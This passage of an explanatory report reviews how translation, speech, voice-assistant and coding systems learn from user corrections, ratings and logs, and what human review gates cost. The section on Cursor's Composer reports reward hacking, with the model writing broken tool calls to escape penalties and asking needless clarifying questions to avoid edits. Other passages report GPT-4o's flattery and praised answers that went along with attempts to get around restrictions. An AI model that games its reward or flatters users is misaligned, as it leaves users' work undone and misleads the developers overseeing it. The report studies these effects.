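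This requires less than 0.1% of the full model's weights. A smaller version stored ten numbers per speaker, which set the mix of ten shared vocabulary profiles. The larger version gained 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU. The smaller one gained almost 1.0 for French and 0.5 for German, but nothing for Spanish. Both versions change a word's score in every context, so a model that raised the score of *unidad* for Ana would also raise it where the source mentions a unit of measurement.

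These gains are much smaller than those of Wuebker and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Michel and Neubig's baseline was a pooled model, trained on the same speakers' sentences without speaker labels. Wuebker and colleagues compared their models with an engine that had not been adapted to the user's texts. Their large gains show the value of learning from a user's material. Much of that value could come from the client's terminology, so the gains don't establish that a separate model for each user is better than one for each client or subject.

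Language models can personalise translations without any change to their weights. When Scalena and colleagues put 20 passages by one literary translator in the prompt, the share of new translations that a classifier attributed to that translator rose from 8–10% to 24–32%, depending on the model. This was still a minority, but the automatic quality score did not fall.

Scalena and colleagues also tested steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. In the basic version, a developer runs the model on prompts with the translator's examples and on prompts with machine translations. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a vector that represents the translator's style, and the developer adds a multiple of it to one layer. The researchers' own method first breaks the activations into more interpretable features and strengthens only those that distinguish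 the translator. This method also made translations more personal without lowering measured quality. Like a stored example or an adapter, a steering vector can serve one user and leave the shared model unchanged.

### What narrow scope costs

Dividing users among separate models leaves each model with less data. If 100 translators each correct a rare term once, a pooled model has 100 examples of the term, each personal model has one, and a new user's model has none. Michel and Neubig warn that a full set of weights for each user can also overfit such small samples.

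Learning per user also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. If a translator overlooks the missing negation in the medical abstract and their personal model learns the error, no other user will see that model's output and correct it. In a chat assistant, personal memory can also encourage flattery. More people see a shared model's mistakes, but a bad correction can affect all of them.

How widely a correction should apply therefore depends on why someone made it. A preference should apply only to that user, and a client's required term only to that client's work. Fixing an error can help everyone, but frequency is a poor test of whether a correction is right, since most translators missed the negation. Agreement between independent translators with different clients is better evidence that a correction should apply widely. In the virtual ward example, such agreement would justify removing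 *sala virtual* for everyone, but not giving everyone Ana's replacement.

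## Field data: products that train on their users' behaviour

Companies that train on their users' behaviour have to decide which actions to count as corrections, because what people do when they shop online, dictate a message or write code depends on much more than the quality of the machine's output. Unlike translators in a trial, who know that researchers will study their edits, these users usually aren't thinking about giving feedback.

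### Stars and clicks at eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested whether shoppers' feedback could improve a translation engine in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* eBay's Spanish site showed machine translations of English product titles. When shoppers moved the mouse over a title, they saw the original and a five-star scale for rating the translation. The researchers analysed 148,000 of these ratings, which covered 69,412 titles.

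Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's ρ = −0.05, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). The annotators worked from written instructions but hardly agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa, κ = 0.12). Three other annotators only had to say whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They were more consistent (κ = 0.45) and accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly the high ones.

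Where shoppers and annotators disagreed, the annotators may have been wrong. Shoppers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, which the annotators rated 4.66 on average. The source lists the varieties "Purple King" and "Green Top Crop", but the translation moves "King" from the first to the second, so the shoppers had some reason to complain. In other cases they may have been rating the picture, the product or their purchase, since eBay had not told them what the stars meant.

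Training on the ratings had no useful effect. The engine scored 28.38 BLEU before training and 28.19 after, the same score as when the researchers assigned the ratings at random. They then trained a program to predict ratings and used its predictions as an additional reward. The predicted rating of the engine's output rose, but BLEU stayed at 28.41, because the program overrated translations with major faults.

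Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the engine to imitate only the title translations rated five stars, which raised BLEU to 34.35. Training on the same number of randomly selected titles gave 34.16, and training on all the titles gave 34.47. The gain came from training on product titles, which were new to the engine, but without the random selection eBay could easily have attributed it to the star ratings.

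Clicks were more useful because the researchers could connect them to what the shopper had typed. eBay translated a Spanish query into English, searched the listings and translated the titles it found back into Spanish. One shopper searched for *candado bicicleta* ("bicycle lock") and clicked on a title that contained *bicicleta* but used *cerradura*, another word for a lock. The reward for a title is

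query recall = query words found in the translated title / words in the query

which is 1/2 here. The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of the title, but its example and its data filter use the length of the query.

The researchers discarded 85% of the logged clicks, including those where the search had probably gone wrong, and kept 164,065. In training, the engine produced five translations of each title, and the method rewarded words that matched the query, with some tolerance for spelling differences. Used alone, this reward would have taught the engine to output only query words, so the researchers combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations.

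| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Logged translations | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Logged translations and click reward | 34.52 | 68.12% |

The click reward raised query recall by about five percentage points but BLEU by only 0.13. The engine learned to use shoppers' search words, but the rest of the title improved little. If a translation drops the "not" from "charger not included", a shopper who searched for a phone may still click, and the reward is unaffected. These results come from stored titles and queries, so they don't show whether shoppers found products more easily.

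### What people think they are rating

Ratings are still hard to interpret. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to inspect 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. They also had 24 eBay employees evaluate a selection of the feedback forms and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

Participants disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the text or the whole feature, even when the feature produced only a single text. Their interpretations varied more when it produced both a text and a list of products. Most preferred thumbs to five stars, which one participant described as "too many shades of gray".

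Some participants in a study by Frik and colleagues saw the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a way to vote, with no room for details. When asked to imagine a harmful answer, several ignored the buttons and looked for a report button or customer support. A company that trains only on thumbs may therefore miss some of the most serious complaints. Thumbs can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI named a reward based partly on them as one cause of the flattery in a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

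The design of the form also affects the data. Some products asked for both praise and complaints on the web but only for complaints on a phone. A developer who pooled the two would get a lower average rating from phone users even if the answers were equally good. Participants liked having a short list of possible problems to choose from, but most were unsure whether they could select more than one or assumed they couldn't. The study had only 13 participants, aged 36 to 70, so it can show that such misunderstandings occur but can't measure how common they are.

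### Corrected dictation

Someone who dictates a message and then fixes the text gives a speech recogniser both the audio and the right words. Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023), in *The Gift of Feedback*, trained a Google speech model on such edits through federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of phones. The recordings stay on each phone, which trains its copy of the model on the edits stored there and returns only the changes to the weights. The server then combines these changes into the next version of the model.

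When the researchers trained on every edited message, the model quickly got much worse. They concluded that many users had changed their minds about what to write. If someone dictates "see you at six" and then changes "six" to "seven", the recogniser made no mistake, but training on the edit teaches it to transcribe "six" as "seven".

Zhou and colleagues therefore drew up a list of 241 words that had recently entered the news or popular culture, such as the footballer Mbappé's name. They trained only on edited messages containing one of these words, because the recogniser had probably got the word wrong. This stabilised the model, and on sentences with the new words, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

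On ordinary speech, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, because training on the new words had overwritten some of the model's earlier learning. Averaging its new weights with the original ones brought the rate back to 4.4% without losing the gain on new words. When the researchers started from a better model, the error rate rose more, from 3.5% to 4.4%, and averaging could not reverse the increase. Training on the original data at the same time did reverse it, and the model still improved on the new words.

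Rare words remained difficult. The model usually stopped making errors on words that had come up at least 100 times, but after 300 rounds about half the list had not come up. The researchers then made phones that had only the more common words less likely to take part. This raised the number of words seen from about 100 to nearly 150 and lowered the error rate on the new words to 15.8%.

The test sentences for the new words came from a speech synthesiser, so the figures don't show how much dictation improved for users. The filter also discards every correction of an older word, even if the recogniser transcribed it wrongly. For the long term, Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the handmade list with words that many users correct. An error in the recogniser would affect many people, while a user's change of mind usually affects only one message.

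### Rephrased requests to Alexa

Users of a voice assistant often correct it by asking again. Amazon's Alexa transcribed one request as "play maj and dragons" and could not find the artist. Some users gave up, while others repeated the request until Alexa transcribed it as "play imagine dragons". *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from the successful attempts. When another user makes the failed request, the system silently replaces it with the successful one.

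The system takes three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and groups requests that follow each other within 45 seconds. A session counts as a failure if the user says "stop" or leaves after Alexa couldn't carry out the request. Every other session counts as a success. For a request s and a possible replacement t, the system calculates

score(t) = P(session ends successfully straight after t) × (average number of times a session that starts with s reaches t)

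and makes the replacement if the best score is higher than the chance that a session ends successfully straight after s. Suppose that 5% of sessions starting with "maj and dragons" succeed without another attempt, half move on to "imagine dragons", and 90% of those then succeed. The score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well above 0.05, so Alexa makes the replacement.

The system stores each replacement as an entry in a database that it updates daily, and no model weights change. As with a translation memory, Amazon can delete a single bad entry, but until it does, the entry affects every customer who makes that request.

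Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 replacements to be accurate. In a live comparison, replacement reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after launch, replacements that made requests significantly more successful outnumbered those that made them significantly less successful by 11.8 to 1. That ratio counts each distinct replacement once, regardless of how many people it affected.

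Some bad replacements came from users who had changed their minds. Alexa learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" into one for "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that users may have settled for a similar title while the original request usually failed. If the original title later becomes available, the replacement prevents people from getting it. Amazon therefore blocks any replacement that fails more often than the original request.

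### When a fix hides the original error

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem, which was caused by retraining on later logs. Suppose Alexa often mishears a request for the song "Team" as "play theme", and the system learns to replace this with "play team by lorde". Users get their song and stop rephrasing. In the logs for the next training run, "play theme" is followed by success, so the system treats the request as one that needs no correction and drops the replacement. The errors return, users start rephrasing, and the system learns the same replacement again.

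This resembles Ana and Bruno's dispute over one term, in which a satisfied user stops supplying evidence, but here it can happen without any disagreement between users. Once a fix works, users stop making the corrections that were the evidence for keeping it.

Treating every replacement as if the user had said it causes the opposite error. If Alexa replaces the good request "play la da dee" with "play lady", the user has to repeat the original request. The log then shows a session that began with "la da dee" and went wrong, so the good request appears to have caused the failure.

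The 2022 system compares sessions in which Alexa replaced a request with sessions in which it left the same request alone. It estimates

P(success rate with replacement > success rate without replacement)

allowing for the number of sessions behind each rate. If the probability is high, training treats the replacement as a useful step towards success. If it is low, training largely ignores the replacement. The comparison works only if Alexa leaves some requests unchanged, so that the original error remains visible.

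When the researchers repeatedly retrained both versions on new feedback, the old version became less accurate and the new one improved. In a live test across six languages, customers using the new version had 22.7% (German) to 31.2% (French) fewer failed requests than those using the old one. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that if a popular replacement suddenly becomes wrong, its long record of success can outweigh new complaints for some time, and many customers may get the wrong result before the system drops it. To limit the damage, Amazon uses separate checks that update more often.

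### From a keypress to new weights

The code editor Cursor updates its models' weights several times a day by training on user behaviour. SpaceX has since renamed the editor Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*), but the developers' accounts of this training use the old name.

Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next change, handles more than 400 million requests a day. The developers use a policy gradient to turn the rewards for its suggestions into new weights:

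gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log p(action | code)]

At each step, the model either makes a particular suggestion or shows nothing. Each acceptance changes the model's weights to make that suggestion more likely in similar code, and each rejection makes it less likely. With the simplified rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, a kind of suggestion that programmers accept one time in ten earns an average of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so the model learns to make it less often.

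The formula holds only if the actions come from the model that the developers are updating. Old logs contain no reactions to suggestions that the old model never made. eBay's researchers had to work with logs from an earlier engine. Cursor instead gives users the new version and collects their reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

Another option is to hide a model's weaker suggestions without retraining it. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 outside analysis of GitHub Copilot, which found that a small separate program scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those scoring below 15%. They preferred to train Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, because it already had a detailed representation of the code.

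The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, they would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 and rejected 700. The new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 303 and reject about 487.

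The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions. A model can achieve this by suggesting nothing when its confidence is low, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that Tab writes better code.

### Composer and two cases of reward hacking

Composer, Cursor's larger model, edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person instructing the model. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how they used real sessions for training instead.

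The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. The company's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and a training run uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Once the new version passes the automatic tests, it goes to users and the five-hour cycle starts again. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained, but each cycle still needs a lot of data because individual reactions are noisy.

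In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company does not give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margin of error. If 10% of answers had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. Small gains like these could add up over many releases, but the published figures don't show how many releases they took.

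Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by writing broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these examples never received a negative reward.

If success earned a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call avoided this expected penalty because it removed the example from training. The developers fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

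The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward limited how often Composer asked. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The developers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

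Tab also gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion. This is less harmful for Tab than for Composer, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked Tab for anything, whereas one who gives Composer a task expects it to act.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will object to tricks. That is plausible for broken calls and endless questions, which leave the task undone, but less convincing when the user can't see the fault. A programmer may keep an edit with a security hole for months, and it will count as a success if success is measured by edits kept.

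### Learning from the code that users leave in place

Cursor's models learn from a reward, whereas the Chinese company Tencent trained a model to imitate the user's finished code, which served much like a post-edit. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to CodeBuddy, a coding tool with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud.

When the tool receives a request, it records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the text between them as the programmer works. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the tool treats this text as the finished solution. The text may be many lines long, so a language model cuts it down to the part that would have made a useful suggestion at the time of the request. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the tool should have suggested anything.

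The developers fine-tuned the model on 50,000 of these examples. They limited the number in which the right answer was to suggest nothing, because too many made the model offer suggestions too rarely. At this scale, one such example for every ten others worked best. They also reduced the share of very short completions, such as closing brackets, and of unusual edits that looked like large pasted blocks.

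Over five months, as the developers improved this process, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, whose code had not been used for training, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The tool's share of all code written also increased, from 36.1% to 40.6% for external users. This increase makes it unlikely that the acceptance rate rose merely because the tool made fewer suggestions, a possibility that the figures for Tab don't rule out.

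A suggestion can be easy to accept and still be wrong, so Dong and colleagues go too far when they describe these measures as impossible to game. They acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround instead of a good solution. When a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without noticing the mistake, the mistake ends up in the training data, like an error that a post-editor misses.

### Complaints in logged conversations

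Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from the follow-up messages in chat logs.

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their method, which lowers the probability of words that a user objected to. They used 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. These conversations came from a curated subset, only about 3% of the full collection, that is rich in complaints and requests for changes.

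Training on these conversations raised all five benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When the model was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, both scores rose less, and its score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, but its score on those hard questions fell even with the curated data.

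Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, because older and weaker models had written many of the answers and users had often been dissatisfied with them. Users' follow-up messages let a model learn from a bad answer without copying it. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone can't distinguish fair complaints from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

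Liu and colleagues reported less encouraging results in 2025. They took conversations in which users had complained and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers, either after seeing the complaint or from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned smaller models on 20,000 of these answers. The table shows how one of the smaller models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data, scored on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

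| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions, but on the complex ones it left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which gets in the way when a request is already clear and detailed. As at eBay, the comparison with random data matters, because it shows that much of the improvement on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, not from feedback.

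Praise was also a risky training signal. In logs from a site where people test chatbots, many of the answers that users praised had gone along with attempts to get around the model's restrictions. A developer who trains on every praised answer would make the model more likely to go along with such attempts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and the usual way of testing it is flawed. They had two models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing it increased the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and had a strong language model judge which revision was better. The judge chose the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time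 for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's.

Liu and colleagues relied on automatic judges, which will underrate training on complaints if they overlook such fixes. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to decide whether a problem had been fixed. Its agreement with a human check was good for errors the researchers had planted (κ = 0.81) but weak for real conversations (κ = 0.24). The check also tested whether the answer addressed the complaint, which a model can do more easily if it has seen the complaint. Human ratings of both revisions would better settle the dispute.

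### Who measures success, and for how long

Products in use provide evidence that laboratory studies can't, because users have their own goals and errors have real consequences. But the company usually chooses the measure, runs the comparison and decides what to publish. It may never publish a failed attempt to learn from users, which makes eBay's negative result on star ratings unusually valuable.

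| System | Comparison | Period reported | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eBay clicks | Stored titles and queries | No live test | BLEU and query recall |
| Google dictation | Test recordings | No live test | Word error rate |
| Alexa, first version | Live test against no replacement | Over two weeks | Failed requests |
| Alexa, revised version | Live test against the first version | Nearly six weeks | Failed requests |
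| Cursor Tab | Previous model | Not given | Suggestions and acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer | Live test | Not given | Edits kept, complaints and response time |
| CodeBuddy | Monthly figures, and old against new model | Five months | Acceptance rate and share of code written |

A live test that randomly assigns users to versions can show that an update changed users' behaviour. The monthly figures for CodeBuddy are weaker evidence, because the users, their projects and the product could all have changed over five months. Even a well-run live test can't show that its measure reflects what users need. Amazon used a machine-learning model to decide which requests had failed, so the model's errors would also distort the test. The acceptance rates reported by Cursor and Tencent are close to what their training was designed to increase.

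Where companies reported a duration, most of the live tests lasted weeks. Amazon monitored the first Alexa system for more than nine months, with weekly checks by annotators, but published only a general statement that customers' experience had improved. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A bug that appears a month later can't affect the reward for the edit that caused it, and by then Composer's developer may have released more than a hundred new versions of the model.

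## Review before learning: what approval of corrections costs and prevents

A developer can review user corrections in four ways before they have a lasting effect. A person can check each correction before the system learns from it. A program can filter the corrections instead, as when Google kept only the dictation edits that contained a recent word. The developer can test the updated model before release, as Cursor does. The developer can also release the update, monitor the results and undo it if they are bad, as Amazon does by blocking Alexa's replacement requests when they fail more often than the originals.

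| Gate | What it can catch | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person checks each correction | A wrong term, a changed meaning, one client's rule in another client's text | Errors that the reviewer also overlooks |
| A program filters corrections | Patterns that someone has described in advance, such as passwords or the wrong language | Fluent mistakes that fit no pattern |
| Tests before release | A general loss of quality, or a failure on something in the test set | Rare errors, and behaviour that nobody thought to test |
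| Monitoring and rollback | Harm that shows in users' behaviour | Harm that users don't notice |

Checking corrections one at a time also misses cumulative problems, such as thousands of acceptable edits that together push a model towards one translator's style. Tests before release can instead miss rare individual problems. If a bad correction spoils one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests has only about a 10% chance of including a spoiled one. Tests also depend on what the developer decides to measure, and OpenAI's tests did not stop an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

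Rollback does not protect people who used the system before the developer noticed the problem, and it can discard good corrections along with bad ones. If a shared model learns from 10,000 corrections a day and the developer finds a fault after three days, returning to the last good version undoes 30,000 corrections.

### What "confirmed" means in translation software

Translation companies already use human approval for their translation memories. In memoQ, a program for professional translators, confirming a segment immediately saves it in a working memory. memoQ's *Project* documentation describes a separate master memory for finished work. At the end of a project, a manager copies segments into the master memory and can select them by whether the translator, a first reviewer or a second reviewer confirmed them. The manager can also copy segments of every status, which lets unreviewed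 segments in. Gridly's *Working TM and master TM (Translation Memory)* describes the same division between working and master memories for another translation platform.

Adaptive engines can learn from a translation before any reviewer has read it. When a translator confirms a segment in Lilt, the model learns from it as a correct translation. Each of these models is specific to one customer's data. Lilt uses general-purpose data to update the baseline model shared by all customers, about once a year, so a mistake confirmed by one customer's translator doesn't affect other customers.

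Often nobody but the translator reads a confirmed segment. Girletti (2024), in *Working with Pre-translated Texts*, surveyed in-house language services at Swiss companies. Of the 26 that used machine translation, 14 never had a second linguist revise post-edited texts, 6 sometimes did and 6 always did. When revising translations of any kind, 11 of these services sent the reviser's corrections back to the translator as suggestions, so the translator made the final decision on what entered the translation memory.

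Vendors warn customers about bad corrections. Translated's *How Continuous Learning Loops Improve AI Translation Over Time* uses the term "loop contamination" for when a model repeats inconsistent or incorrect edits in later segments. Stringer (2026), writing for the translation company RWS, advises buyers to decide who may feed corrections back and how to audit what changed, but gives no figures on how many bad corrections these controls stop.

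### What a second reader changes

*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) measured how much translations changed in the two usual stages, editing and review. Fifteen professionals edited Czech translations of 99 English segments. Most of the translations came from 13 translation engines. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the edited versions, with instructions to fix only true errors. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarity was 0.73 between the original translations and the edited versions, and 0.93 between the edited and reviewed versions.

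Reviewing took 3.42 seconds per word, compared with 5.66 for the first edit. Reviewers changed much less, but they still took 60% as long because they had to read everything.

A text that reviewers barely change may still be bad. The researchers also gave reviewers unedited output from one engine. The reviewers changed it only slightly (similarity 0.92), although they gave it the worst error rating of any text. First-stage editors, who expected to correct drafts, changed the same engine's output more (0.80). People seem to edit according to the job they think they have, and a reviewer who expects finished work may leave too many errors uncorrected.

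Similarity scores also don't measure whether the changes were improvements. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Human-Only*. Professionals revised human translations once or twice, with different people each time, and expert raters then marked the remaining errors. The table gives penalty points per segment, so lower is better.

| Version | English–German | Chinese–English | Relative cost of human work |
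| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translation | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1.0 |
| Revised by one person | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| Revised by two people in turn | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Revised by a language model | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.0 |

The second human revision raised the cost without reliably improving on the first. Each revision is assumed to cost 60% as much as a translation, and the cost of running the model is not included.

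Human revisers also made fewer changes when the text came from a person. They changed 35% of the segments in the German human translations but 68% in the output of the best translation engine, even though the human translations had more major errors (263 against 211) and a worse overall score. Liu, Riley and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar. If so, a human reviewer is likely to miss errors in another person's corrections, and a language model might find more of them. But a model that rewrites freely also adds unnecessary changes, so a developer could have it flag doubtful corrections for a person to decide on.

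Reviewers can also approve a false correction. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators check error markings on machine translations. When the markings came from another person, the checkers deleted 21% to 25% of them and changed about 12%. They also added new markings equal to 55% to 59% of the original number, so most of their edits marked errors the first person had missed.

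The study also included false markings planted on text that three earlier raters had all left unmarked. Checkers accepted 13% of these unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. Individual checkers varied widely. The median English–German checker accepted 13.5% and one accepted 78.8%, so the reliability of a single reviewer's approval depends on who that reviewer is.

Over-correction is especially hard to review consistently. In *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, Guerberof Arenas had three professionals check the same 24 Spanish translations of a software text, 3,576 segments in total. They agreed on whether a segment contained an error 73% of the time, but they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance, because most segments had no marked error. When asked to mark over-corrections as well, one reviewer marked 4, another 10 and the third 146. The reviewers knew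 that over-corrections would not count as errors, so two of them may not have bothered to mark them. Reviewers can also add unnecessary changes of their own. In Girletti's comparison, people revising human translations made slightly more optional changes than post-editors did.

### Edits held for approval on Wikipedia

None of these studies followed a gate that a large public used every day. Wikipedia has run such a gate with FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits from untrusted users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Only registered users can earn trust, and they do so through activity. The German edition, for example, requires at least 300 edits, with comments on at least 30.

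Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions for a year before and a year after each adopted the system. They fitted a separate trend for each edition and tested whether the monthly figures jumped or changed direction at adoption. They measured changes in standard deviations of each edition's own monthly figures so that large editions would not dominate.

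Visible damage, measured as the number of edits that readers could see before someone reversed them, fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts, 1.76 for first-time registered editors and 1.27 overall. A large fall was almost inevitable, since readers can't see an edit that the software is holding. The fall does show that volunteers rejected many bad edits before publication, but not how many bad edits they approved or how many good ones readers had to wait for.

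Volunteers reversed about the same share of edits after the approval system was introduced as before, so the system did not teach people to make better edits. It also did not drive most contributors away. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations, while first-time registered editors showed no clear change. Tran and colleagues write that the fall was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their p-value of 0.003 is below their threshold of 0.00625. Newcomers became about 2% less likely to return. With only 17 editions, the study could easily have missed other effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and it had no comparison group of editions without the system.

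Review delays varied widely between Wikipedia editions. The German edition had 19,994 users with the right to review, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. The editions also differ in how many edits they receive and how active their reviewers are, so the number of reviewers can't explain the whole difference. In April 2017, Wikipedia's parent foundation stopped new installations of the review system because of technical problems and the staff time they required.

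Wikipedia's results don't transfer directly to a system that learns. Reverting a bad edit fully restores the page, but a bad correction is much harder to remove from a model's weights, so reviewing corrections before training is more valuable. The delay may also be a bigger drawback, because translators want corrections to take effect at once.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

Suppose that users make 10,000 edits a day and a reviewer can check 700. Full review takes 10,000/700 = 14.3 people, so the company needs 15. With fewer, the backlog grows every day:

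backlog after t days = (edits per day − checks per day) × t

Ten reviewers can check 7,000 of the 10,000 edits that arrive each day, so after 30 days 90,000 edits are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest first, a new edit then waits about 13 days (90,000/7,000), and the wait keeps growing. Fifteen reviewers can check 10,500 edits a day, which is enough for an ordinary day but leaves little room for a busy one. If 12,000 edits arrive in a day, 1,500 are left over and take three ordinary days to clear.

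The assumed rate of 700 checks per seven-hour day allows 36 seconds for each check. The Czech segments averaged 25 words and took about 86 seconds each, at 3.42 seconds per word. Guerberof Arenas' reviewers were faster, averaging 29 to 38 words a minute, but they read the same text 24 times. One reviewer took two and a half hours on the first copy and 37 minutes on the quickest.

| Speed, for segments of 25 words | Seconds per check | Checks per person in seven hours | People for 10,000 edits a day |
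| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed | 36 | 700 | 15 |
| Spanish study, fastest reviewer | 40 | 630 | 16 |
| Spanish study, slowest reviewer | 52 | 486 | 21 |
| Czech study, average | 86 | 295 | 34 |

At the Czech rate, review would take more than twice the staff. That rate may be too slow for simple approval, because those reviewers also corrected the text and classified its errors. At the same speed per word, a reviewer could do 700 checks a day if segments averaged about ten words, as they might in a software menu. No reviewer in either study worked full days for months, so the table doesn't account for fatigue.

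### Choosing which corrections to check

A company that can't check every edit could check a random sample. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 edits are harmful and reviewers have time to check 2,000. A random sample of 2,000 will include about 100 of the harmful edits and miss about 400. The company can also use the sample to estimate how common harmful edits are, because their share of the sample will usually be within one percentage point of the true 5%.

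Checking the riskiest cases first should catch more. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests this on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Its best simple score for ranking passages was

0.7 × novelty of the source passage + 0.3 × distance from other models' translations

The highest-scoring 20% of passages contained an estimated 61% of the major errors and 38% of all errors. Among passages not used to design the score, the top 20% contained an average of 55% of the major errors. If harmful edits were as easy to rank, the same 2,000 checks would catch about 275 of the 500 harmful edits instead of 100.

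Ranking corrections by this score assumes that it can detect errors in people's edits, which is a big assumption because the score predicts errors in machine translations. It might rate a translator's wrong edit to a routine sentence as low-risk. A company should therefore also check some edits at random, since reviewers who see only the edits ranked riskiest can't find out what the ranking misses.

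The company must also decide what to do with the 8,000 edits that nobody checks. Learning from them would include the remaining harmful edits in training, while discarding them would lose many good ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound on learning from partial edits describes this trade-off. Learning from only a random fifth of the edits makes the part of the bound that shrinks with experience √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Rejecting bad edits reduces the part that never shrinks. In the earlier example, where a tenth of edits lowered quality by 0.2, catching 55% of those harmful edits would reduce this part from 0.044 to 0.020.

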